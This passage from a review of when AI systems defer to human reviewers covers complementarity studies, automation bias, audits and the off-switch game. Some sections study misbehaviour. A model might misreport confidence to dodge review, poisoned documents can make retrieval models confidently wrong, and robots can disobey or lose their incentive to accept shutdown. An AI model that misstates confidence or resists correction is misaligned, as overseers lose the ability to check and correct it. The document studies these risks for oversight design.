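Jain also directed a larger project in 2026, which Xu, Dahmani and colleagues describe in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources covering general knowledge, graduate-level science, logic puzzles, long documents, fact-finding and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. The model was GPT-5-mini, and 420 people recruited online answered without assistance. The researchers dropped one source because the model got 98.3% of it right. They used 40% of the remaining items to set thresholds and the other 952 to test them.

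The model was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the majority of human raters was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four items, better than the model alone. The majority was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule could have reached about 78%.

People did badly even where the model was least confident. On 122 such items, individuals were right 28.4% of the time and the majority vote was right 35.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the model. When the model was wrong, individuals were right 19.3% of the time.

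Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose to 38.3%, mostly because people adopted right answers. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's preferred answer was right. Where that answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and people still adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time.

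The researchers also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people the parts on which the model was unsure. This helped with fact-finding but failed on every deception item. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split this item into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

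The model's confidence also didn't help in choosing which deception cases to review, with an AUROC of about 0.5 on those cases compared with about 0.81 on the whole benchmark. But people and the model had different strengths. In one set of conversations, people noticed an assistant coaxing out a researcher's email address, while the model noticed suspicious links. An operator might therefore do better to route such cases by type of threat than by confidence.

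Xu and colleagues could not distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from zero. They estimate that they had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of that size. Their participants were lay people, and specialists might have done much better on the graduate-level science.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies differ mainly in how far people trailed the model across all items. The human majority was 7 points less accurate than the model in the fact-checking study and 19 points less accurate in the wider one. On the low-confidence items, the majority led by 11 points in the fact-checking study but still trailed by 2.5 in the wider one. The shift in people's favour was therefore similar in both, at about 18 and 16.5 points. This comparison is approximate because the low-confidence items in the wider study had a different mix of tasks from the full set.

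The type of task also matters. On the 180 fact-finding questions in the wider study, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, a gain of only three questions. Jain and colleagues found the same 1.6-point gain. People could search the web, which helps much more with fact-finding than with logic puzzles. All twelve fact-finding questions that people got right and the model got wrong needed only a single lookup.

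Averaging over many tasks, as Xu and colleagues did, can also hide a few where routing works well. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), a model's high-confidence labels reached the 85% accuracy target on six of 14 labelling tasks. On an empathy task, the model labelled 78% of the items with at least 90% confidence, and 62% of those labels were wrong.

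### How people respond when a model defers

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people answer differently once they know that a model has deferred to them. Participants judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model was unsure about roughly 1% of the photographs, and deferring only those would cut the monthly review from about 300 hours to at most three.

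The researchers showed 198 people 80 photographs that the model had deferred, chosen so that the model was right on half. They varied whether people saw the model's prediction and whether people were told that it had deferred. The bottom row of the table is calculated from averages in the paper.

| Human accuracy | Not told of the deferral | Told of the deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
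| Prediction shown | about 56% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred helped, possibly because they concentrated harder on photographs they expected to be difficult. Showing them the model's prediction reduced their accuracy. When the prediction was wrong and the interface didn't mention the deferral, accuracy fell to 41.9%, compared with about 51% on the same kind of photograph in the other conditions. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

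In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that a deferral message can also mislead. They asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which may have up to three causes at once. A model gave a separate prediction for each cause. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced the model's wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you" but showed most of the right ones. The table covers the withheld predictions.

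| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. They may still have read it as a "no", or paid more attention to the causes that the model gave predictions for. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. The overall difference in accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not statistically significant.

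Bondi and colleagues asked participants one question per photograph, so when the model deferred, participants had no other predictions about that photograph to compare the deferral with. If a model answers some parts of a case and defers on others, its operator should test for the pattern that Jabbour and colleagues found.

### Fatigue, rare errors and lost practice

Reviewers' accuracy also varies over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In the running example, if reviewers changed 16% of the right outputs to wrong ones instead of 5%, the net number of errors removed would fall from 175 to 98.

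Mou and colleagues also found nine people in the CIFAR-10H labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks. The researchers selected these nine because their accuracy fell, so the finding doesn't show how common such declines are.

One proposed system uses a reviewer's recent record to decide whether to defer the next case, but it can see that record only on cases it has already deferred and someone has since verified. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the number of cases the reviewer has handled. Each review can make the reviewer less accurate on later ones, so the model may do better to keep a moderately hard case and save the reviewer for a harder one. Both methods improved accuracy in tests,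 but the tests used simulated reviewers.

Attention also declines over long, repetitive tasks, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. This is a particular concern when people watch for rare events. Deferral makes errors more common in the queue, but someone auditing the unreviewed outputs in the running example would find only about one error in every 45 outputs.

Over a longer period, reviewers who see only deferred cases may lose skill, because they get no practice on routine cases and may forget what an ordinary one looks like. Jain and colleagues' raters improved with experience, from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, but they worked in short sessions that included easy sentences. Their improvement is therefore weak evidence about specialists who spend years on hard cases alone. Mixing some routine cases into the queue would keep reviewers in practice, though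 they would rarely find an error in those cases.

### How many deferred answers must be wrong

Whether review helps depends on three quantities, all measured on the deferred cases. Let *e* be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, *f* the share of those wrong answers that reviewers correct, and *s* the share of right answers that they spoil. Review removes more errors than it adds when *ef* > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as

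*e* > *s*/(*s* + *f*).

The table applies this formula to individual reviewers. If the share of wrong answers is above the break-even level, review reduces errors.

| Reviewers | Corrected (*f*) | Spoiled (*s*) | Break-even share wrong | Actual share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, no assistance | 61.5% | 28.7% | 32% | 39.5% |
| Jain and colleagues, with quotations | 64.0% | 20.7% | 24% | 39.5% |
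| Bondi and colleagues, prediction hidden | 50.5% | 33.7% | 40% | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues, no assistance | 19.3% | 56.5% | 75% | 62% |

Premise 4 therefore held for fact-checking, barely held for the wildlife photographs and failed for the wider set of tasks. The cost of the reviews, which these figures leave out, raises the break-even level further.

The same reviewers can reduce errors with one model and increase them with another. In the running example, 30% of the deferred outputs are wrong. Unassisted reviewers as accurate as Jain and colleagues' would correct about 185 of these but change about 201 correct outputs to wrong ones, a net increase of 16 errors. With quotations, they would correct 192 and change 145 to wrong ones, a net decrease of 47 errors.

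An operator can improve the balance by deferring fewer cases if the lowest-scoring cases contain a larger share of errors. Assigning several reviewers to each case can also help. In Jain and colleagues' follow-up, individuals were right on 75.1% of the deferred sentences and the majority vote was right on 84.5%, but each sentence took about six ratings.

Reviewers' accuracy on ordinary work is a poor guide to their accuracy on the cases a model defers. Individual volunteers had labelled about 96% of a broader set of Serengeti photographs correctly, while Bondi and colleagues' participants labelled about 60% of the deferred ones correctly. The participants and the mix of photographs differed, but the gap is large enough to justify measuring accuracy on the deferred cases themselves, with the same screen and messages that reviewers will see in use.

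## Errors made with high confidence

Even perfectly accurate reviewers can correct only the outputs they see. Premise 5 requires that the confident errors nobody checks (200 of the 500 in the running example) be few and mild enough to accept.

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost called the errors a model makes with high confidence its "unknown unknowns". Errors made with low confidence are known unknowns, and people find them by checking the cases where the model is least certain. Attenberg and colleagues pointed out that those cases are the wrong place to look for unknown unknowns.

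Their example is a firm that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the firm's classifier is right about 95% of both hateful and harmless pages. Someone checking random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier had labeled harmless.

"Beat the Machine" paid people to find web pages that would fool a classifier, and paid them more the more confident the classifier was in its wrong answer. The classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages submitted for hate speech, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly across its confidence scores. In a quarter of the errors that people found for hate speech and adult content, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless. This kind of search can't measure how often a model makes such errors, because people submit only the pages they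 expect to fool it.

### How much a model's wording reveals

Many users see no confidence score and can judge a model's confidence only by the wording of its answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download. Each question had a clear version and one with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. They recorded whether the models hedged with phrases like "I think".

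The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but hedging was only a weak sign of error overall (AUROC 0.56). Someone who checked only the hedged answers would therefore read about 17% of all answers and find about 25% of the errors. When a question was missing a detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and they hedged their wrong guesses about as rarely as their wrong answers to clear questions. The study counted answers with milder words such as "likely" as unhedged, and it ran the models with little or no reasoning.

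Asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't always help identify its errors. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small language model that runs on users' devices. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, and 67.9% of its factual answers were both wrong and given a confidence of at least 80.

### False beliefs learned from data

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier trained on photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the classifier can ignore noses and whiskers. It then labels every white dog as a cat with high confidence.

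Because such errors cluster, finding one helps reviewers find others. Lakkaraju and colleagues took the cases that a model had labelled with over 65% confidence and grouped those with similar features and scores. A reviewer checked one case from each group, then mostly returned to the groups where errors had turned up, with occasional checks elsewhere. When the training photographs had gaps like the one in the example, this method worked better than checking confident cases at random or starting with the least confident of them. It can't find errors whose recorded features look the same as those of correct answers.

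Language models also repeat false beliefs. Semantic entropy can't detect an error that appears in every sample, but a second model sometimes can. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample. They combined a probe on the model that wrote the answer with a probe on another model that read it. On repeated errors, this raised the average AUROC from about 0.75 to 0.83, even though the probes had been trained on a different dataset.

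Models make some confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly but got wrong when the prompt was worded differently. In three small models, 9–43% of these errors were made with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that existing methods for reducing errors had limited effect on these high-certainty errors.

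Farquhar warned in a 2024 University of Oxford statement that the most dangerous failures come "when a system does something bad but is confident and systematic". A systematic error affects every similar case, and high confidence keeps those cases from reviewers.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Confidence scores also become less reliable on inputs unlike those in the calibration data. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts a 2019 finding by Ovadia and colleagues that calibration can get worse on such inputs even where accuracy partly holds up. Recalibrating on familiar data may not prevent this. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that, after temperature scaling, a preference-trained version of Mistral-7B was still overconfident in its high-confidence answers to unfamiliar questions.

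The damage from applying a confidence method to a new language or subject varies. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method fitted on mathematics problems in some languages and tested on others. The method's calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities, but the change of language voided its statistical guarantee. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that confidence training on mathematics also improved calibration on science and trivia questions, but did not make it reliable there.

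### Inputs built to mislead

An attacker can choose inputs that make a model both wrong and confident. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested six models on 587 questions about 77 invented websites with 15,476 articles. In one condition, the researchers placed a single false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, but its stated confidence stayed high and it searched hardly any more.

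In one case, several articles correctly gave the maximum fine under an invented law as $2.5 million, while one false article gave it as $8.7 million. GPT-4o read only the false article and repeated its figure with 90% confidence. On a sample of 50 questions, people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false articles and 93% with them. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be harder to mislead.

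*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system that looks up building rules in a collection of documents. Answers with the top confidence rating were right 91.4% of the time with a clean collection and 61.6% after the researchers planted false documents. The system gave its top rating to fewer answers after the attack (75%, down from 95%), but its ratings no longer ranked right answers above wrong ones (AUROC 0.489).

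A stricter confidence threshold may not prevent high-confidence errors. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) found that raising the threshold rejected more answers but didn't reliably remove the errors caused by poisoned inputs. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), answers given with higher confidence were more likely to be wrong when the input was poisoned.

*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined wrong answers that models gave after a tool returned contradictory or irrelevant evidence. In 98.2% of these cases, the model assigned its answer a probability of at least 80%. This figure covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether the models assigned higher probabilities to right ones.

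### A model with a reason to avoid review

A model could also misstate its confidence deliberately. If training had left it with a goal that human review would obstruct, it could report 99% confidence in exactly the outputs that a reviewer would reject. Its reported confidence would then be no evidence that those outputs were safe to release. Good calibration on earlier tests wouldn't change this if the model could tell tests from real use.

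Rewards for accurate confidence have the same limit, because a scoring rule penalises overconfidence only when someone checks the answer. If people check only low-confidence answers, the model is not penalised for overstating its confidence in the rest.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, worked out how much a confidence score can reduce review if an adversary chooses the scores, the errors and their order. If at most 10% of errors may escape review, and some errors occur even at the highest scores, no threshold method can guarantee to skip more than 10% of reviews, the same share as choosing cases at random. Scores can reduce review much more when cases come from a stable population.

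### How targeted review hides errors

Targeted review can leave an operator less aware of confident errors than random checking would. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* points out that nobody checks a photograph when the model is certain of its label. A white dog that the model confidently calls a cat therefore never reaches a reviewer.

Reviewers' corrections often become training data, but those corrections would include no white dogs. If developers also train on the unreviewed labels, they train the next version of the model to label white dogs as cats.

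Suppose that, in the running example, retraining on corrections halves the 300 errors that reviewers see but leaves the other 200 unchanged. Reviewers would report half as many errors, but the total would fall only from 500 to 350, and the share that nobody sees would rise from 40% to 57%. An operator who watched only the review queue might decide to review less.

Firms learn of some errors without looking for them. Attenberg and colleagues note that customers report fraudulent card payments, but a firm may never learn that it classified a hateful web page as harmless.

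### What a random audit can establish

The standard remedy is for people to check a random sample of the outputs that would otherwise go unreviewed. If a share *p* of those outputs is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives roughly 3/*n* as the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence when the checks find no errors.

If reviewers find no errors in 300 checks, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no errors, three times the review budget in the running example. Even a 1% error rate would mean 90 errors among the 9,000 unreviewed outputs.

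In the running example, 2.2% of the unreviewed outputs are wrong, so 300 checks would turn up about seven errors. Finding seven puts the upper bound on their error rate at a little over 4%.

This arithmetic assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If auditors miss 30% of errors, 300 apparently clean checks can only support a bound of 1.4%. The bound also applies only to the average error rate across all unreviewed outputs. If 3% of those outputs are in Somali, a sample of 300 will include about nine, and nine clean checks can't rule out an error rate of 28% in that language.

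### Dividing the budget

Random checks find fewer errors than targeted ones. In the running example, suppose the errors in the lowest-scoring tenth are spread evenly. If reviewers check the 700 lowest-scoring outputs and 300 random others, they will find about 219 errors instead of 300. If they move 50 reviews to random checks, they will find about 286. After six batches they will have 300 random checks, which they can pool if the model and the work haven't changed. A new model or a new kind of input is a reason to do more random checks for a while.

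Gibbs and colleagues propose a rule that uses audit results to adjust the confidence threshold. People review every case below the threshold and a small random share of those above it. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly, and each error found above raises it by much more, because the spot checks miss most of the errors there. If 10% of errors may escape and people spot-check 5% of the confident cases, an error found above the threshold moves it 170 times as far as one found below.

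This controls the share of errors that escape review even if the confidence scores are useless, although poor scores mean more reviews. The proof assumes that auditors are always right, and its guarantee is informative only after many errors. With these settings and a step size of 0.01, the guarantee allows the share that escapes to differ from the target by up to 120 divided by the number of errors, which is 24 percentage points after 500 errors and one point after 12,000.

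### When severity should override confidence

Under Chow's rule, an operator can skip reviewing a type of case if its error rate is below *c*/*w*, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the limit is 2%, and about 150 random checks that find no errors are enough to support skipping review. If an error costs 1,000 times as much, the limit is 0.1%, and it takes about 3,000 such checks. An operator who sees only a few hundred of these cases a year can't collect that evidence in time, so people should review all of them, however confident the model is.

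The operator should define these cases by something the model doesn't control, such as the size of a payment or whether an action deletes records. If the model rated severity, its mistakes or false reports could keep a case from review, just as a false confidence score could. The categories also have to be narrow enough to fit the review budget. Irreversible actions, for example, made up an estimated 0.8% of agents' tool calls.

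Random audits are a weak defence against a single disastrous output. If one of the 9,000 unreviewed outputs is a fraudulent payment, 300 random checks have about a 3% chance of including it. A rule that sends every payment above a set amount to a human reviewer would include it if it exceeded that amount, whatever confidence the model reported.

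## When the model is more accurate than its reviewers

Reviewers who are less accurate than the model overall can still improve results if they are more accurate on the cases deferred to them, as the fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues were. As models improve, there are fewer cases on which reviewers are more accurate. The table gives the accuracy of a hypothetical reviewer and three models on 10,000 cases.

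| Cases | Reviewer | Older model | Newer model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 easy | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 1,500 medium | 85% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 500 hard | 70% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| All 10,000 | 92.3% | 92.9% | 96.0% | 97.9% |

All three models are more accurate overall than the reviewer. With the older model, reviewers should take the medium and hard cases, which removes 175 errors. With the newer model, they should take only the hard cases, which removes 25 errors in 500 reviews. With the newest model, no group is worth sending to reviewers, and giving them the hard cases would add 50 errors.

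The newest model still gets 100 hard cases wrong. If reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the reviewers would get 70 of those right, but they would also get wrong 120 cases that the model gets right. To benefit from the 70, an operator needs a signal that separates them from the 120. Such signals are hard to find. The best routing rule that Xu and colleagues tested gained almost nothing from the cases where people were right and the model was wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports many such cases, but none of the methods tested could reliably find them.

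### When teams beat the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone. It beat people alone by 0.46 when they were the better partner, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

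One of the experiments used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this explanation.

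In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Under a deferral rule, the model decides most cases without them. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. The negative average is therefore good evidence against letting people overrule a better model on every case, but weak evidence against deferring a few well-chosen cases to them.

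The pattern has persisted with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of the better partner working alone in the 171 results that allowed the comparison. Teams that divided the work did better on both comparisons, though this is only a correlation across studies. The researchers' checks of the agents' work were also small.

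### Combining a weaker judgment with a stronger one

An operator can also combine the two judgments instead of choosing between them. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, describe a simple way to do this. For a question with two options, let *x* be +1 or −1 depending on a team member's choice, *c* the member's confidence and *w* a weight fitted to past questions with known answers. The team's choice is the sign of

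*S* = Σ *w*(*i*) × *c*(*i*) × *x*(*i*).

The researchers tested the method on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts, each containing one real abstract and one whose results GPT-4 had changed. In total, 171 neuroscientists made 503 judgments and rated their confidence in each. Each of three Llama 2 models chose the version whose wording was more predictable to it, and the size of the difference in predictability served as its confidence. The models were more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved every team of one, two or three models. When the researchers ignored confidence, adding an expert no longer consistently helped.

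Confidence matters because it can show when to follow the less accurate reviewer. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a person 70%, their errors are unrelated, and neither is more confident on some questions than on others. Whenever they disagree, the model is more likely to be right, so the person never changes the answer. Now suppose the person is right 95% of the time on a quarter of the questions and about 62% on the rest, and knows which are which. The person's average is still about 70%, but a team that follows the person on that quarter and the model on the rest is right 84% of the time. If the model were right 96% of the time on every question, following the person would again not help.

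Yáñez and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They avoided the strongest available models and chose test questions on which the gap between models and experts was smaller, because a far better model can leave people little to contribute. Their method also needs a human judgment on every question, so it does not save reviewers' time as deferral does.

A less accurate reviewer's judgment can improve the confidence score even if it doesn't change the answer. In the example where the model is right 80% of the time and the reviewer 70%, the model is right 90% of the time when the reviewer agrees and 63% when the reviewer disagrees. An operator could use disagreement to choose cases for a more careful check.

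The gain from combining forecasts depends on how their errors are related. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats what the others already know. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures, combining the best human's ranking with the best model's gave a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, lower than the model achieved alone. That test used simple averaging and voting to combine judgments.

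Calibration alone can't guarantee that combining a model's judgment with a reviewer's will improve accuracy. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers rules that turn calibrated probabilities from two partners into a yes-or-no answer. Unless a rule in effect always follows the same partner, it will do worse than the less accurate partner under some pattern of errors. The exception is a rule that lets one partner overrule the other only to correct obvious errors. To gain more than that, operators need past cases that show how the model's errors relate to the reviewer's.

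### Information and tests in place of a human verdict

People may have information that the model lacks, even if the model would make a better decision with that information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of a diagnosis that depends on a complex function of a patient's vital signs and on the medical history the patient tells the doctor. With only the vital signs, the model narrows the diagnosis to two equally likely options, so it is right half the time. If the doctor enters the history, the model is always right. Handing the whole decision to the doctor can be worse, because the doctor may not be able to interpret the vital signs as well as the model.

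People may have information about their own wishes and circumstances that a more accurate model lacks. A model may predict better than any doctor how a treatment will affect a patient's sleep and lifespan, but the patient knows more about how much each matters to them. A good enough model might learn to predict those preferences too. Asking the patient would then provide less new information, although the patient could still have the right to be asked.

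Some tasks allow a mechanical check that is more reliable than a human reviewer. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, so a person only has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes problem among the major open problems that AI agents have solved, and OpenAI published a formal proof with its solution. Software tests are similar but cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. With either kind of check, people review the specification instead of the answer.

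### When disagreement means the person is wrong

TheoPhysEval also illustrates the main danger of letting people overrule a stronger model. Physicists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, solved 49. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of its answers wrong. After consulting the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the corrected solutions matched the model's answers.

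Suppose a model is right on 98% of such questions and an expert on 90%, with unrelated errors. Exactly one of them is right on 11.6% of the questions, and it is the model in 84% of those cases. Letting the expert overrule the model would raise the error rate from 2% to 10%. But the questions where only one is right contain nine-tenths of the model's errors, so they are the right ones to recheck. Chandra and colleagues rechecked both solutions in such cases.

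Reopening disagreements can't reveal an error that the person and the model share. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared errors more likely. If a reviewer is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the model, the reviewer will recognise 80% of the model's errors. If both are misled by the same evidence, the reviewer could recognise only 30% of them with the same overall accuracy.

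*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on these correlations that a team must meet to beat both partners. Current models did not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks, and prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's had limited effect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes from theory that when people and AI share much of their information, a team can beat both partners only if the AI is strong enough to help but not strong enough to replace the person. The more information they share, the narrower this range of AI strength becomes.

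In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people with AI assistance made errors more like the model's than people who worked alone did. A reviewer who reads the model's reasoning first may therefore be more accurate on average but less useful as an independent check. An operator can record the reviewer's own answer before showing the model's, though this makes the review longer.

Accuracy on assigned problems also doesn't measure how well a model chooses problems. Chandra and colleagues say that agents are still poor at replacing an intractable problem with a simpler one that is equally interesting, and that the new problems agents propose often focus on dull details. This is their impression from working with the agents, not a measurement. For now, it suggests physicists can contribute more by choosing problems than by checking algebra.

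### The off-switch game

A model may also have reason to defer because it is unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but does not know exactly what that person values. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, where *U* may be negative.

| Robot's choice | Person switches it off | Person lets it continue |
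|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | *U* | *U* |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A person who knows *U* and chooses rationally will allow the action only when *U* is not negative. With E for the robot's expected value, the gain from waiting is therefore

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

This is never negative, because the person blocks the action only when it would do harm. It is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*.

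*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example in which an assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob considers every value in a range equally likely. The last column of the table gives a threshold for Alice's chance of answering wrongly, which is the same whatever she really prefers. If her chance of error is above that threshold, Rob does better by booking without asking. The 31% figure and the bottom row are further applications of Neth's calculation.

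| Possible value to Alice | Expected value of booking | Expected value of asking | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

As Rob becomes surer that Alice will like the hotel, asking her becomes less useful, and a smaller chance that she makes a mistake is enough to cancel the benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's uncertainty about what to do is low, and the toddler would use an off switch badly, so the car should not offer the toddler one.

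They also derive the gain for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction).

π′ measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value. A correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the corrections were random.

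The robot's uncertainty about the value of its actions has to match how much it doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Most confidence measures in use try to capture calibration on questions of fact, which isn't enough, because a model can be right to be certain about what a drug does and still be too certain that the patient wants it.

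### How long the incentive lasts

The game has only one round, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns from a series of orders. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that works out what the person wants and acts on it can do better than one that always obeys. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

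This result assumes that the robot can represent everything the person cares about. When the researchers removed some of these features from its model, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient, but it still did better than the blindly obedient robot. A robot can partly detect missing features by obeying for the first few rounds and checking whether the orders fit its model. If they don't, it should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience while their models of people are imperfect.

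Critics doubt that uncertainty can keep a highly capable system under control. A system that can learn people's preferences by watching them may eventually know enough to expect no benefit from asking, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Ignoring a mistaken person does no harm by that person's own standards if the robot has learned correctly, but a robot with a wrong model of human values may be equally sure of itself, and nobody can correct it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which programming errors in the robot's model of human values remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

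Neth adds that an agent can value information without deferring. If Alice has a 2% chance of answering wrongly in the second hotel example, Rob loses nothing by listening to her, but he will book the room whatever she says. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the person is imperfectly rational, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a weaker incentive to defer when the robot is too certain.

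Unequal information weakens an AI's incentive to defer even when the person makes no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that an AI that observes everything the person observes never needs to defer. In one example, an assistant has code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the operating system is the old or new version, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. Old code gains 3 points on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. New code gains 5 on the new system but crashes the old one, losing 5. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the pair averages at most 1 point. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, they average 1.75. Garber and colleagues also found games in which giving the person more information makes the AI defer less.

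Other designs are meant to work without relying on uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal for agents with incomplete preferences. These agents would have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, so they would have no reason to resist shutdown.

### Accuracy, legitimacy and protection

Operators defer to people for three different reasons, and greater competence in the model affects each differently.

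If accuracy is the only goal, a system should defer to reviewers only while they are more accurate than the model on some identifiable group of cases. After that point, reviewers can still supply missing facts or an independent judgment if their errors differ enough from the model's. Operators have to test whether they do again with each new model.

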